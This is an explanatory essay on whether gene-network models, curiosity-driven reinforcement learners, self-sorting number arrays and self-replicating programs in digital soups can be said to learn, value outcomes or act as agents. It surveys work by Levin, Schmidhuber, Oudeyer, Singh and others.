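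One could still object that moving between existing states isn't learning. *Pavlov Learning Machines* (2022) points out that retrieving a pattern from a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns in its connection strengths, doesn't change the network's basins of attraction; only storing a new pattern does. By this standard, training a gene network looks more like retrieval, because the trained behaviour was available from the start and the stimuli only selected it.

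But whether something counts as part of a network's state or as a connection depends partly on how someone writes the model down. In the four-node example, the memory node works as a connection strength between bell and response, zero when it is off and one when it is on. Samuel's weights were numbers in a computer's memory, and fixed instructions updated them. If the weights count as part of his program's state, one could say that its rules never changed either. This is roughly what Turing had in mind when he compared a learning machine to a country with a fixed constitution.

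The objection therefore doesn't show that the networks fail to learn. Stable states can explain a network's learning without ruling it out, just as synapses can explain a dog's. The more important difference from Samuel's procedure is in what the networks can learn. His procedure could keep adjusting 16 weights in response to errors for as long as the program played. The four-node network can store one yes-or-no fact, which its rules already provided for, and the biological models could not add a second association without losing the first.

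### Training and causal emergence

In 2025 Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin studied how training a gene-network model affects its causal emergence. Measures of causal emergence estimate how much a description of a whole system captures that descriptions of its parts leave out.

*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) explains one approach to causal emergence, which looks for synergistic information, or information about the future that no part provides by itself. Suppose two genes switch on and off at random, except that the number of active genes always stays even or always stays odd. Looking at one gene doesn't reveal whether the next number will be even or odd, but looking at both does. The two genes together therefore provide one bit of information that neither provides alone, although the rule governing them is ordinary.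 Causal emergence in this sense is compatible with the view that the parts determine everything.

*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) reports that training increases causal emergence, and that networks with more of it tend to learn better. It also reports that certain stimuli can erase a memory without changing any connections, but that the gain in causal emergence remains, an effect the preprint calls a ratchet.

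If the gain survives when the learned response has gone, it can't be measuring only the memory. The equations are the same before and after, so the stimuli must have left the network in a different state or pattern of activity, with its nodes more closely coordinated. This shows that the network's history affects it, but it is weak evidence of a mind. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found cases of causal emergence under every measure of causation it assessed, using small models in which a coarser description smooths out noise. A high value can therefore occur in systems that nobody would think can learn or want anything.

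### Who chooses the bell and the food

These results depend more on the experimenter's choices than Pavlov's did. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023), a paper from Levin's group, reports that the same network can show different kinds of memory depending on which nodes the observer treats as controls and which as the readout. Pavlov also chose his bell and decided to measure saliva, but food already mattered to the dog, which would look for it when hungry whether or not anyone was running an experiment.

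In the network models, the unconditioned stimulus is any node that changes the response. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2013 model of associative learning in gene networks, uses a more natural stimulus: stress, such as heat or toxic chemicals. Stress matters to a living cell because it can kill the cell. The equations describe how stress affects other variables, but they would run just as well if every value stood for something harmless.

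This dependence remains when a learning rule is built into real cells. In *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria* (2026), bacteria carry adjustable weights in small rings of DNA called plasmids, and an antibiotic lowers the weights of the active populations. The bacteria learned to play tic-tac-toe, but the operator chose the lessons and decided which cultures to penalize for a lost game.

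Someone has to choose which three nodes play the roles, but the equations then determine whether the conditioning works, and anyone can check it, so the gene-network results are not arbitrary. The conditioning could also be useful. Levin and Biswas propose pairing a drug that has harmful side effects with a harmless one until the harmless drug produces the benefit alone. If that worked in patients, describing the network as trainable would be justified by Levin's own standard of prediction and control. So far the surveys have shown conditioning only in simulations of isolated networks.

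The researchers who built the models didn't program the conditioning or set it as a task. But nothing in a trained network seeks the response or does anything to bring about the bell.

The networks do have goals in the minimal sense. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, examined 30 continuous models and found several steady states that the networks reached despite noise, sudden pushes and simulated barriers. They call these "goal" states but say the term does not imply purpose. They used a search program that set itself varied targets and tried to reach them, because random trials missed much of what the networks could do. The curiosity in this experiment was in the search program, and its designers had built it in.

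## Programs that are built to be curious

Computer scientists have been writing curiosity into programs since about 1990, long before Etcheverry and colleagues used it to explore gene networks. The programmers define a quantity that goes up when the program learns something, and the program acts to increase it. In computing, "intrinsic motivation" usually means a quantity of this kind. Programmers write this motive into the code, whereas Levin reserves the term for tendencies that nobody put there.

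### How a program learns from a reward

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called a reward, which can be zero or negative. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which it adjusts to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Many actions pay off only later, so the learner estimates how much future reward each action leads to. A common method called Q-learning updates the estimate, Q, after every step:

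Q(new) = (1 − α) × Q(old) + α × (reward + γ × Q of the best next action)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience can shift the estimate, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. If α is 0.1 and an action with an estimate of 0 earns a reward of 1 with nothing to follow, its estimate rises to 0.1. The next time the learner takes the action that led up to it, that earlier action's estimate rises a little too, so the reward's effect gradually spreads back to earlier steps.

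The reward does the job that the fixed piece advantage did in Samuel's checkers program, which also corrected earlier scores by later ones.

### A reward for making progress

A simple way to make a program curious is to reward it for being surprised. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a learner from 1990 whose reward was proportional to its prediction errors. Such a learner can keep earning reward from pure noise, because noise stays unpredictable. A version from 1991 instead rewarded improvement in the predictions.

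In Schmidhuber's general theory, the program keeps a model of everything it has observed, and the model has a cost, measured in bits. The cost is the length of the model plus the length of the corrections needed to reproduce the observations exactly. After the program learns something, it compares the two models on the same history:

reward = cost of the old model − cost of the new model

Schmidhuber illustrates this with red boxes that contain new, learnable patterns and blue boxes that contain noise. The made-up figures below are for boxes that each display 100 black or white squares.

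| What the box shows | Wrong guesses | Cost before learning | Cost after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank the program knows | 0 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| New stripes | about 50 | 100 bits | 20 bits | 80 |
| The same stripes again | 0 | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 |
| Random squares | about 50 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 |

A program rewarded for progress does best by opening the next new red box, because it earns nothing from random squares or from what it already knows. A program rewarded for each wrong guess would end up watching the random squares forever.

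The total number of bits has to include the length of the model. Otherwise the program could be rewarded for memorising the random squares, because it would then make no mistakes about them. When the model is counted, memorising them only moves 100 bits from the corrections to the model, so the total stays the same.

Nobody can compute the ideal version of this measure exactly, and the programs that Schmidhuber describes approximate it using only part of their history.

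### A robot on a play mat

Noise is a more pressing problem for robots. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out that a robot seeking surprise might keep driving fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

Rewarding progress solves this but creates a new problem when a robot can do several things. If its average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it looks at the floor, then switching from gripping to looking appears to be an improvement of 0.7. The robot could earn reward just by changing activities, without learning anything.

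Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore measures progress separately for each kind of situation. It begins with a single region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected enough examples, the algorithm splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors:

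progress = average error a little earlier − average error now

The averages typically cover about 25 predictions and are 15 predictions apart. The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each one falls into, and usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random to collect examples in other regions too.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this in a simulation, where a wheeled robot could make sounds that caused a toy to jump to it, stand still or move at random. The robot first concentrated on making the toy jump, which was the easiest behavior to predict, and then on making it stand still, when its distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely made the sound that set the toy moving at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

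They then put a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected whether something was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. At the start, it had no information about how its movements affected these readings.

In the run described in detail, the robot began by acting at random. It then stopped biting and bashing for a while and only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and then bashed without looking anywhere in particular. It went back to moving its head, but now kept looking around one of the toys. Then it began biting the toy it could bite, and finally it bashed the other toy while looking at it.

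Each run with the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The full sequence (looking first, then badly aimed biting and bashing before well-aimed biting and bashing) appeared in 34% of runs. In every run the robot reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it reached a period of repeatedly bashing the right toy.

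The robot's usual order of looking, then biting, then bashing makes sense if easier things yield progress sooner, since looking has two settings to vary, biting three and bashing four. Its designers supplied the biting movement and the toy, but nobody told it to bite the toy or set that as its task. It bit the toy because its predictions about biting were improving faster than its other predictions, and it loses interest in the toy once it can predict the result.

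### When evolution chooses the reward

Oudeyer and colleagues chose learning progress as the reward themselves. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), asked which reward an evolutionary process would choose. They separated an agent's reward from its fitness, which stands for reproductive success, and looked for the reward function r* that leads to the fittest lives on average:

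r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns throughout its life using r, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many environments.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

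Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version rewarded eating, but it also favoured opening boxes. A hungry agent lost 0.05 in reward per step, but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward played with the boxes during the foodless half of their lives and learned the way to them, so they were prepared when the food arrived. They ate more than agents whose reward depended only on whether they had just eaten.

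The difference was much larger in a second experiment. A worm appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and after the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when they were both in the same place.

| What the agent got a reward for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

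The agent that was rewarded only for eating typically got stuck after its first meal, because its simple model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. The best reward function gave far more weight to trying actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place (0.989) than to eating (0.147), and the agent that used it ate almost 400 times as much as the one rewarded only for eating.

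Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Animals that find eating and play rewarding leave more offspring, so evolution has made both rewarding. Eating contributes more directly than play, so people call its reward extrinsic and play's intrinsic. Even sex doesn't guarantee offspring, so every built-in reward falls somewhere on a continuum of how directly it contributes to reproduction.

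This is persuasive about where rewards come from, but it leaves the psychological distinction standing, since a child at play isn't pursuing offspring.

### What recent theories maximise

Recent work tends to look for one general quantity from which curiosity and much other behaviour would follow. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* reviews several candidates, which rely on entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero.

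Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define it as the mutual information between an agent's past actions and future states, which the agent tries to maximise. If nothing is random, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach:

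empowerment = log₂(number of reachable states)

An agent's empowerment is 2 bits on an open floor with four possible moves, and 1 bit in a dead end, where it can only back out or stay put. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids dead ends.

Information gain is the amount of uncertainty that an observation is expected to remove:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − expected H(beliefs after)

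The maximum occupancy principle instead favours a wide variety of actions and situations. The value of a state is the expected sum, over all future steps t, of:

γᵗ × [H(choice of action) + w × H(next state)]

Here γ discounts the future as before, and w sets how much variety in outcomes counts compared with variety in actions. In one comparison from the review, a simulated ant rewarded for moving right learned to run right and did little else, while an ant that followed the maximum occupancy principle walked, jumped, turned and rotated.

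These agents also keep themselves supplied with energy, although they get no reward for eating. An agent with no energy can only stay where it is, so running out ends all variety in its behavior. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports that a maximum occupancy agent roamed widely and often switched between food sources when it had plenty of energy, and became much more single-minded when its energy fell below about 15 units.

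Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats these theories as different ways of keeping entropy as high as certain constraints allow. They still lead to different behaviour, and each has an extreme case that Wiener would have recognised as a badly specified purpose. The review describes a maximum occupancy agent that never leaves an enormous roulette table, and an agent seeking information gain that watches a noisy television for ever because it can't detect that there is nothing to learn.

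The review also has its own definitions, under which a reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the agent's state and action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. The reward for opening boxes in the first experiment by Singh and colleagues comes from a fixed table of states, so it counts as extrinsic. Computer scientists therefore don't agree on where intrinsic motivation begins, but all the definitions here apply to a quantity that the agent acts to increase.

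### Prescribed or not, valued or not

Such a quantity ranks outcomes. In the minimal sense needed here, an agent values an outcome if some part of the agent ranks it above the alternatives and guides the agent's actions accordingly. The agent doesn't have to feel anything. Singh and colleagues point out that a reward in these programs is an abstract signal, and that the learning algorithm works the same way whatever the signal stands for.

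One way to test for a ranking is to reverse it and leave everything else alone. Samuel's example of give-away checkers works this way. If someone reversed the sign of learning progress in the play-mat robot, the robot would choose whatever was making its predictions worse. A sorting cell with its comparison reversed sorts in descending order. So the sorting cells do rank the two possible orders of a pair of values, even though nothing ranks the order of the whole row.

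Clustering has no ranking to reverse, and none of the rules compares algotypes. If speed explains the clustering, swapping the speeds of the slow and fast cells would still produce clusters.

Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that certain algotypes "like to hang out with their buddies", and stressed that the clustering required no computation beyond the sorting. But a cell that liked being near its own kind would need at least one step whose result depended on whether its neighbors were of that kind. The lack of any extra computation is therefore a reason to doubt that anything in the program values the clustering.

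Whether a behaviour is prescribed and whether the system values it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Something in the system ranks it | Nothing in the system ranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed | Winning at checkers; learning progress in the robot; the order of a pair of sorting cells | Sorted order from a fixed list of swaps, worked out in advance |
| Unprescribed | (no clear case so far) | Clustering; temporary falls in Sortedness; conditioning in gene-network models |

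The steady states that gene-network models return to after a disturbance are harder to classify. They are goals in the minimal sense, but nobody has identified a part of these models that ranks one state above another.

A program in the empty position would value something that its author had neither written in nor asked for, so its motive would be its own in both respects. Several cases come close. The robot valued biting the toy, the checkers program valued freedom to move, and the maximum occupancy agent valued food when it was short of energy. Nobody prescribed these preferences, but each depended on a prescribed ranking and would disappear or reverse if that ranking were removed or reversed.

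The agents that played with boxes come closer still. A search through thousands of possibilities, rather than a person, determined how much opening a box should be worth. Because this reward does not fade with experience, an agent moved to a world where the boxes never contained food would presumably keep opening them, which would serve nobody's purpose. This is very nearly a counterexample to Samuel's claim about authorship. But the finished agent's reward table contains the preference, which makes it prescribed in the sense used here, and Singh and colleagues had included the state of the boxes in the search so that it could reward play.

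A proper example would need a ranking that forms without anyone writing it or selecting for it. *Empowerment* (2013) raises the possibility that a drive towards empowerment might turn out to follow from physical principles, though this is speculation. Anthrobots could be a biological example if something in their cells ranks a scratch among neurons above the bare dish. They do settle in such scratches, but this doesn't show that they have a ranking, since they might simply get caught there.

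### Drives that evolution installed

Someone on Levin's side can object that this asks too much of programs. People did not choose hunger, fear or curiosity either. These drives evolved, and nobody concludes that a hungry person has no motives, so a motive can't be ruled out just because it was built in.

There is good evidence that animals find exploring rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues recount that psychologists tried and failed to explain curiosity as something animals learn because exploring leads to food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this connection. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. A learned reward also loses its effect if it is no longer paired with the original reward, but the chance to explore stays attractive without such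 pairing. Solms suggested on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that part of the mammalian dopamine system treats some uncertainty as its normal state, so that boredom works rather like hunger.

More generally, any agent, whether animal or program, has to start from some preference it was given. If a motive counted only when its owner had chosen it, the owner would need an earlier motive for that choice, and another before that. The 2026 review calls this regress the "homungoalus" problem and ends it with a single objective that the agent does not choose.

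This reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses the robot's curiosity because engineers wrote it. One can still doubt that the robot enjoys learning, but the origin of its reward is not a good reason to doubt it.

The comparison with evolved human drives does much less to support intrinsic motivation in the sorting array. Everyone agrees that nobody built in the cells' tendency to cluster. The objection is that nothing in the cells ranks clustering above not clustering, and how humans got their drives doesn't affect that. Evolution gave the curious child a preference for new things, but the cells have no preference for their own kind.

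The reply also weakens Levin's test of origin. If human curiosity is a genuine motive even though selection produced it, then intrinsic motivation doesn't require a lack of selection. A lack of selection isn't enough either, as the example of particles separating in a jar of water showed. Passing this test was the main reason to count clustering as an intrinsic motivation.

Being selected for a behavior also isn't enough to show that something has a motive. Evolution selected hearts that pump blood, but a heart doesn't want to pump. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) likewise argues that evolutionary theory is not enough to capture what defines an agent, and turns to how living things keep their internal conditions stable.

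Experimenters can detect a ranking without knowing where it is, by making an animal give something up to get what it wants. According to the review, monkeys give up some of their reward to get information that brings them nothing in return. Sorting cells never do anything similar, because they never pass up a swap to stay near their own kind. This test works even if, as Levin's side could argue, a ranking need not be a separate line of code, just as no single neuron holds a monkey's curiosity.

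## Whether any of this is agency or cognition

Looking for a ranking is one way to decide whether a program acts on its own behalf. Researchers have proposed several other tests, which give different results even for a household thermostat. The sorting cells are a good case to try them on, because anyone can read all of their code.

It helps to distinguish agency, cognition and felt experience. Agency is roughly the capacity to steer events towards a goal. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) uses "cognition" for the computation between perceiving and acting, which lets a system use memory or prediction to respond to more than the present moment. Felt experience is what pain or boredom is like for whoever has it. A thermostat steers a room's temperature but has no memory, while a gene-network model can retain a pairing of two stimuli even though it does nothing to bring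 either of them about.

### The tools that change a system

Levin places systems on a scale of persuadability, according to which tools change their behaviour most efficiently. Someone has to rebuild part of a mechanical clock to change what it does, but can adjust a thermostat by changing the set temperature, without knowing how the boiler works. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards and punishments, without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument. The further along the scale a system is, the less the experimenter needs to know about how it works inside.

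Levin holds that experiments should determine a system's position. The right position is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams places it too high, because they don't help predict what it does. Someone who places an animal too low has to micromanage it.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, defend the use of mental terms on the same practical grounds. They follow William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. For them, an agent is any system that can promote its goals, which may include a virus, a computer program or a corporation. A system has a goal whenever the tools of cybernetics or behavioural science work well on it. It must at least have persistence, meaning it keeps working towards the goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, meaning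 it can start from different places and someone can change its goal. A thermostat meets this standard, unlike a lump of granite. Levin and Resnik add that evidence of intelligence can come only from experiments that disturb the system, not from complex or unpredictable behaviour.

By this standard, the sorting program is about level with the thermostat when it comes to order. An experimenter who wants descending order can reverse the comparison in every cell and leave the swaps to the program. Clustering has no equivalent setting. To raise the final aggregation from 0.7 to 0.8, the experimenter would have to work out new rules or speeds for the cells and run the program to test them, which is much more like rebuilding a clock. Training would not help either, since the cells keep almost no record of the past.

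The gene-network models seem to belong further along, and Levin and Resnik give the conditioning of these networks as an example of learning. But the models' placement should also reflect the effort of finding a trainable network. The search program had to try every assignment of roles, which can mean thousands of attempts for one network. Until someone can predict which nodes will work, persuading a network this way will take a fair amount of computation.

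### Whether talk of wanting predicts the array

Levin says that persuadability is closely related to an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses its physical make-up, the design stance uses what it is built to do, and the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and desires. Bourrat and Barron (2026) explain in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that Dennett thought people may describe a system in terms of desires when this helps them predict and explain it, without having to suppose that it has some irreducible purpose inside.

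A row of 100 different numbers can start in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ arrangements, and "it wants ascending order" correctly predicts the end of an undamaged run from any of them. Without that description, one would have to follow about 2,475 swaps for a row of bubble cells. But the design stance works equally well here, because "it is built to sort" gives the same prediction without mentioning a desire. Both descriptions fail when an immovable frozen cell splits a row of bubble cells in two, and one then has to work out the result from the cells' rules.

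The claim "the cells want to be near their own kind" does much worse. It predicts the early rise in clustering, but it wrongly suggests that rows with repeated numbers will go on clustering once they are in order, and that bubble and insertion cells will keep their clusters in such rows. It also suggests that a cell will sometimes give up a swap to stay near its own kind, but no cell ever does.

One can keep the description by adding that the desire is weak, or that the cells cannot act on it once the row is sorted. But those additions come from reading the rules, so the description no longer saves any work. The competing explanation, "faster cells arrive first", is at least as short as "they like each other" and much shorter than a full list of swaps, and it explains why the clusters fade.

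Levin and Resnik have a better argument in the other half of their standard, which is whether a way of talking leads to new discoveries. Their outlook met that standard when Zhang and colleagues found the clustering. They found it because they treated numbers as if they were cells with abilities of their own, and then mixed two kinds in one row as a biologist might. A programmer who thought of sorting only as a procedure had little reason to try this.

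This does not mean the cells have the desire. Bourrat and Barron accept that supposing a goal can suggest good hypotheses, even about things that are unlikely to have one. They warn that the same habit can hide important details and misdirect research. Biologists once thought of worker bees as serving their queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her. Levin's question about whether the cells need time together before they cluster may be a small example, because the cells have no way to remember their neighbours.

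### Whether the system would act differently

Prediction has another weakness as a test of agency. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a definition based only on what a system actually does may count such a rock as an agent. They propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

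Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is therefore:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose.

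A further test shows what the mouse values for its own sake. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which means it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

By this test, Samuel's checkers program valued pieces for their own sake, though Samuel made it do so to help it win. If freedom to move stopped helping it gain pieces, the program would learn to give that feature less weight. But if gaining pieces stopped helping it win, the program would still try to gain them, because Samuel had fixed the weight it gave them.

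A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that when a program has finished learning and no longer changes, generally only the training process counts as an agent, because it would have produced different behaviour in a different world.

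The sorting cells resemble the thermostat. If someone altered the program so that the command to move left sent a cell right, the cell would keep issuing the same command. Zhang and colleagues would have written a different rule if commands had worked that way, because they wanted sorted rows. Clustering fails the test even if we include the programmers, since they would have had no reason to change the rules if clusters had stopped forming. The table gives the results, and its first two examples come from Kenton and colleagues.

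| System and what it might be aiming at | Adapts by itself | Adapts together with whatever produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, blocking a pipe | No | No |
| Thermostat, warming a room | No | Yes |
| Sorting cells, order | No | Yes |
| Sorting cells, clustering | No | No |
| Samuel's program while learning, gaining pieces | Yes | Yes |

In a causal test for clustering, two cells would swap values but each algotype would stay where it was. No swap could then affect the clustering, so a system that swapped in order to cluster would have no reason to continue. But a sorting cell decides by comparing values, so it would make the same decision as before whenever it had the same rule and the same values to compare. This is clear from the code without running the experiment.

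Breaking up the clusters partway through a run would instead test whether something other than speed helps them form. A fair test needs a control in which the cells differ only in speed, such as the bubble rows suggested earlier, in which half the cells skip some of their turns. The experimenter would adjust the number of skipped turns until these control rows clustered, on average, as strongly and as early as rows of bubble and selection cells. If no number of skipped turns achieved this, that alone would suggest that something besides speed matters, such as how far a cell can jump.

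The experimenter would then stop both kinds of row at the same stage, perhaps 40% of the way through, and shuffle the mixed cells' algotypes and the control cells' speeds, leaving every number in place. The experimenter would also have to move the selection cells' targets back to the left end. If the mixed rows then regained more of their clustering than the control rows did, the speed explanation would be incomplete. With 100 runs of each kind and a typical variation of 0.05 between runs, chance would usually separate the two averages by only about 0.007, so a difference of 0.02 would be fairly convincing.

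Even a strong recovery would not make the cells agents in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl after being pushed, and it is not an agent in that sense.

### Choosing what to measure against

Levin and Resnik count a thermostat as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues do so only when its designers are included as part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such disagreements are unavoidable, because measuring agency requires first making some choices that are not determined by the system being measured. They call a set of these choices a reference frame.

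Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts what it does in light of them. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice. For example, the boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the investigator puts into the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the rule that maps inputs to outputs has to change.

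Goals are the hardest condition to establish. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The problem also has a mathematical version, in which a system gets zero reward whatever it does, so every possible behaviour maximises its reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show what goal a system has, and one needs a further principle to rule out implausible goals.

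This is persuasive up to a point, and the sorting program illustrates it. One can draw the boundary around a cell, the row, or the row and its programmers, and the verdict on sorted order changes when the boundary includes the programmers. But once someone has chosen a boundary and a test, the code determines the answer, and clustering fails the causal test with any of these three boundaries.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong. They leave open how to choose a good one, and suggest predictive power as a possible guide. They also haven't yet defined a frame mathematically. Physicists can reconcile a speed measured from a moving train with one measured from the platform by converting one into the other, but nobody has a similar method for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another.

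### Having something to lose

Some philosophers and biologists think that a system has goals of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence, and that all these tests leave out this most important condition. A bacterium has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself or it ceases to exist, so things can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone is watching.

Bourrat and Barron turn a version of this idea into a practical test for biological systems. The test is to take something out of its usual place, put it down at a random spot in its normal environment, and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell or a hive of honeybees could. A human gene could not, and neither could a heart, which has to be connected to the body in a particular way. They consider anything that passes a candidate for having goals, but leave open whether it has them.

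The sorting cells do not meet this condition, because their existence does not depend on what they do. A row of numbers stays in the computer's memory whether it is sorted or jumbled, clustered or mixed, and even a frozen cell lasts as long as the others. A thermostat also fails the condition, since it does not depend on the warmth of the room to stay intact.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe purposive behaviour as managing tensions between several goals. They discuss infants who keep reaching for a toy where they have found it several times, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. No cell in the sorting program ever has to manage a conflict between sorting and clustering, although Levin's account, in which the numbers cluster when the pressure to sort allows it, sounds similar to Barandiaran and Rama's.

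The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger and several colleagues went further in 2024 and argued that agency is not computational at all. They reason that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, while a living thing must work out what matters to it before it can apply any rule. Jaeger also attacked Levin's framework in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame", which *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) describes as caustic. Levin rejects a sharp line between life and machinery. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* presents his case that poorly defined notions of "machine" mislead readers and hold back several sciences.

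If Jaeger and his colleagues are right, no program could qualify, however it behaved. A narrower version of this view can be tested on programs that must do something to keep existing.

### Programs that begin to copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Two of these copy a single byte. The others move the read and write positions, raise or lower a byte by one, or mark the ends of a loop.

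In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the result as one program, up to a limit, and then splits it back into two halves. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing in the set-up scores the programs or rewards copying.

In about 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first such program appeared around epoch 2,355. Another program they illustrate uses a loop that copies one byte, moves the read and write positions, and repeats. It copies itself backwards, but the copy works because the program reads the same in both directions.

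Copying programs spread because, when one meets an ordinary program and runs first, it overwrites that program with a copy of itself. Ordinary programs have no comparable way to increase their numbers.

Most self-copiers arose from programs rewriting themselves and one another. To check whether soups contained a self-copier from the start, the researchers ran 1,000 random soups for only 128 epochs, and one took over in three of them. When they planted a self-copier by hand, it took over in 22% of runs of that length. These figures suggest that about 14 of the 1,000 soups had a self-copier at or near the beginning, far fewer than the 400 or so in which one eventually took over. Random mutation was also unnecessary. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, the share of soups taken over rose to about half.

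Whether self-copiers arise depends heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers managed to write took 60 bytes, and none arose in random soups. They then designed a variant in which a self-copier took only 25 bytes. None arose there either after billions of executions, although a planted one often took over.

This copying is unprescribed in the sense used here, since no instruction copies a whole program and the system sets no such task. But it owes more to design than the clustering does, because the researchers were looking for self-copiers and gave the programs an instruction that copies a byte. The first self-copier in a soup also passes Levin's test of origin, but its descendants do not, because once copying begins, programs that copy better become more common, which makes the later programs products of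 selection.

### Whether copying gives a program a stake

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also gave the programs polynomials to calculate. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. They spread the programs over 32 areas, each with its own polynomial, such as a quadratic. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs became more likely to interact with a partner. One that failed still had a 30% chance of interacting.

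A correct answer gave the program only an opportunity to copy itself, and the program needed its own copying code to use it. Copying and calculating nevertheless evolved together from random bytes.

The first successful copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact copiers later replaced them. These used the LDIR instruction, which copies a whole block of memory, and needed only a few bytes, leaving room for calculation. Compact copiers also took over without the tasks, because they survived mutation better, but the tasks made this happen faster.

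Cicala and colleagues then made calculation costly. A program that passed its test had the following chance of interacting:

chance = 1 − C × (steps used / 512)

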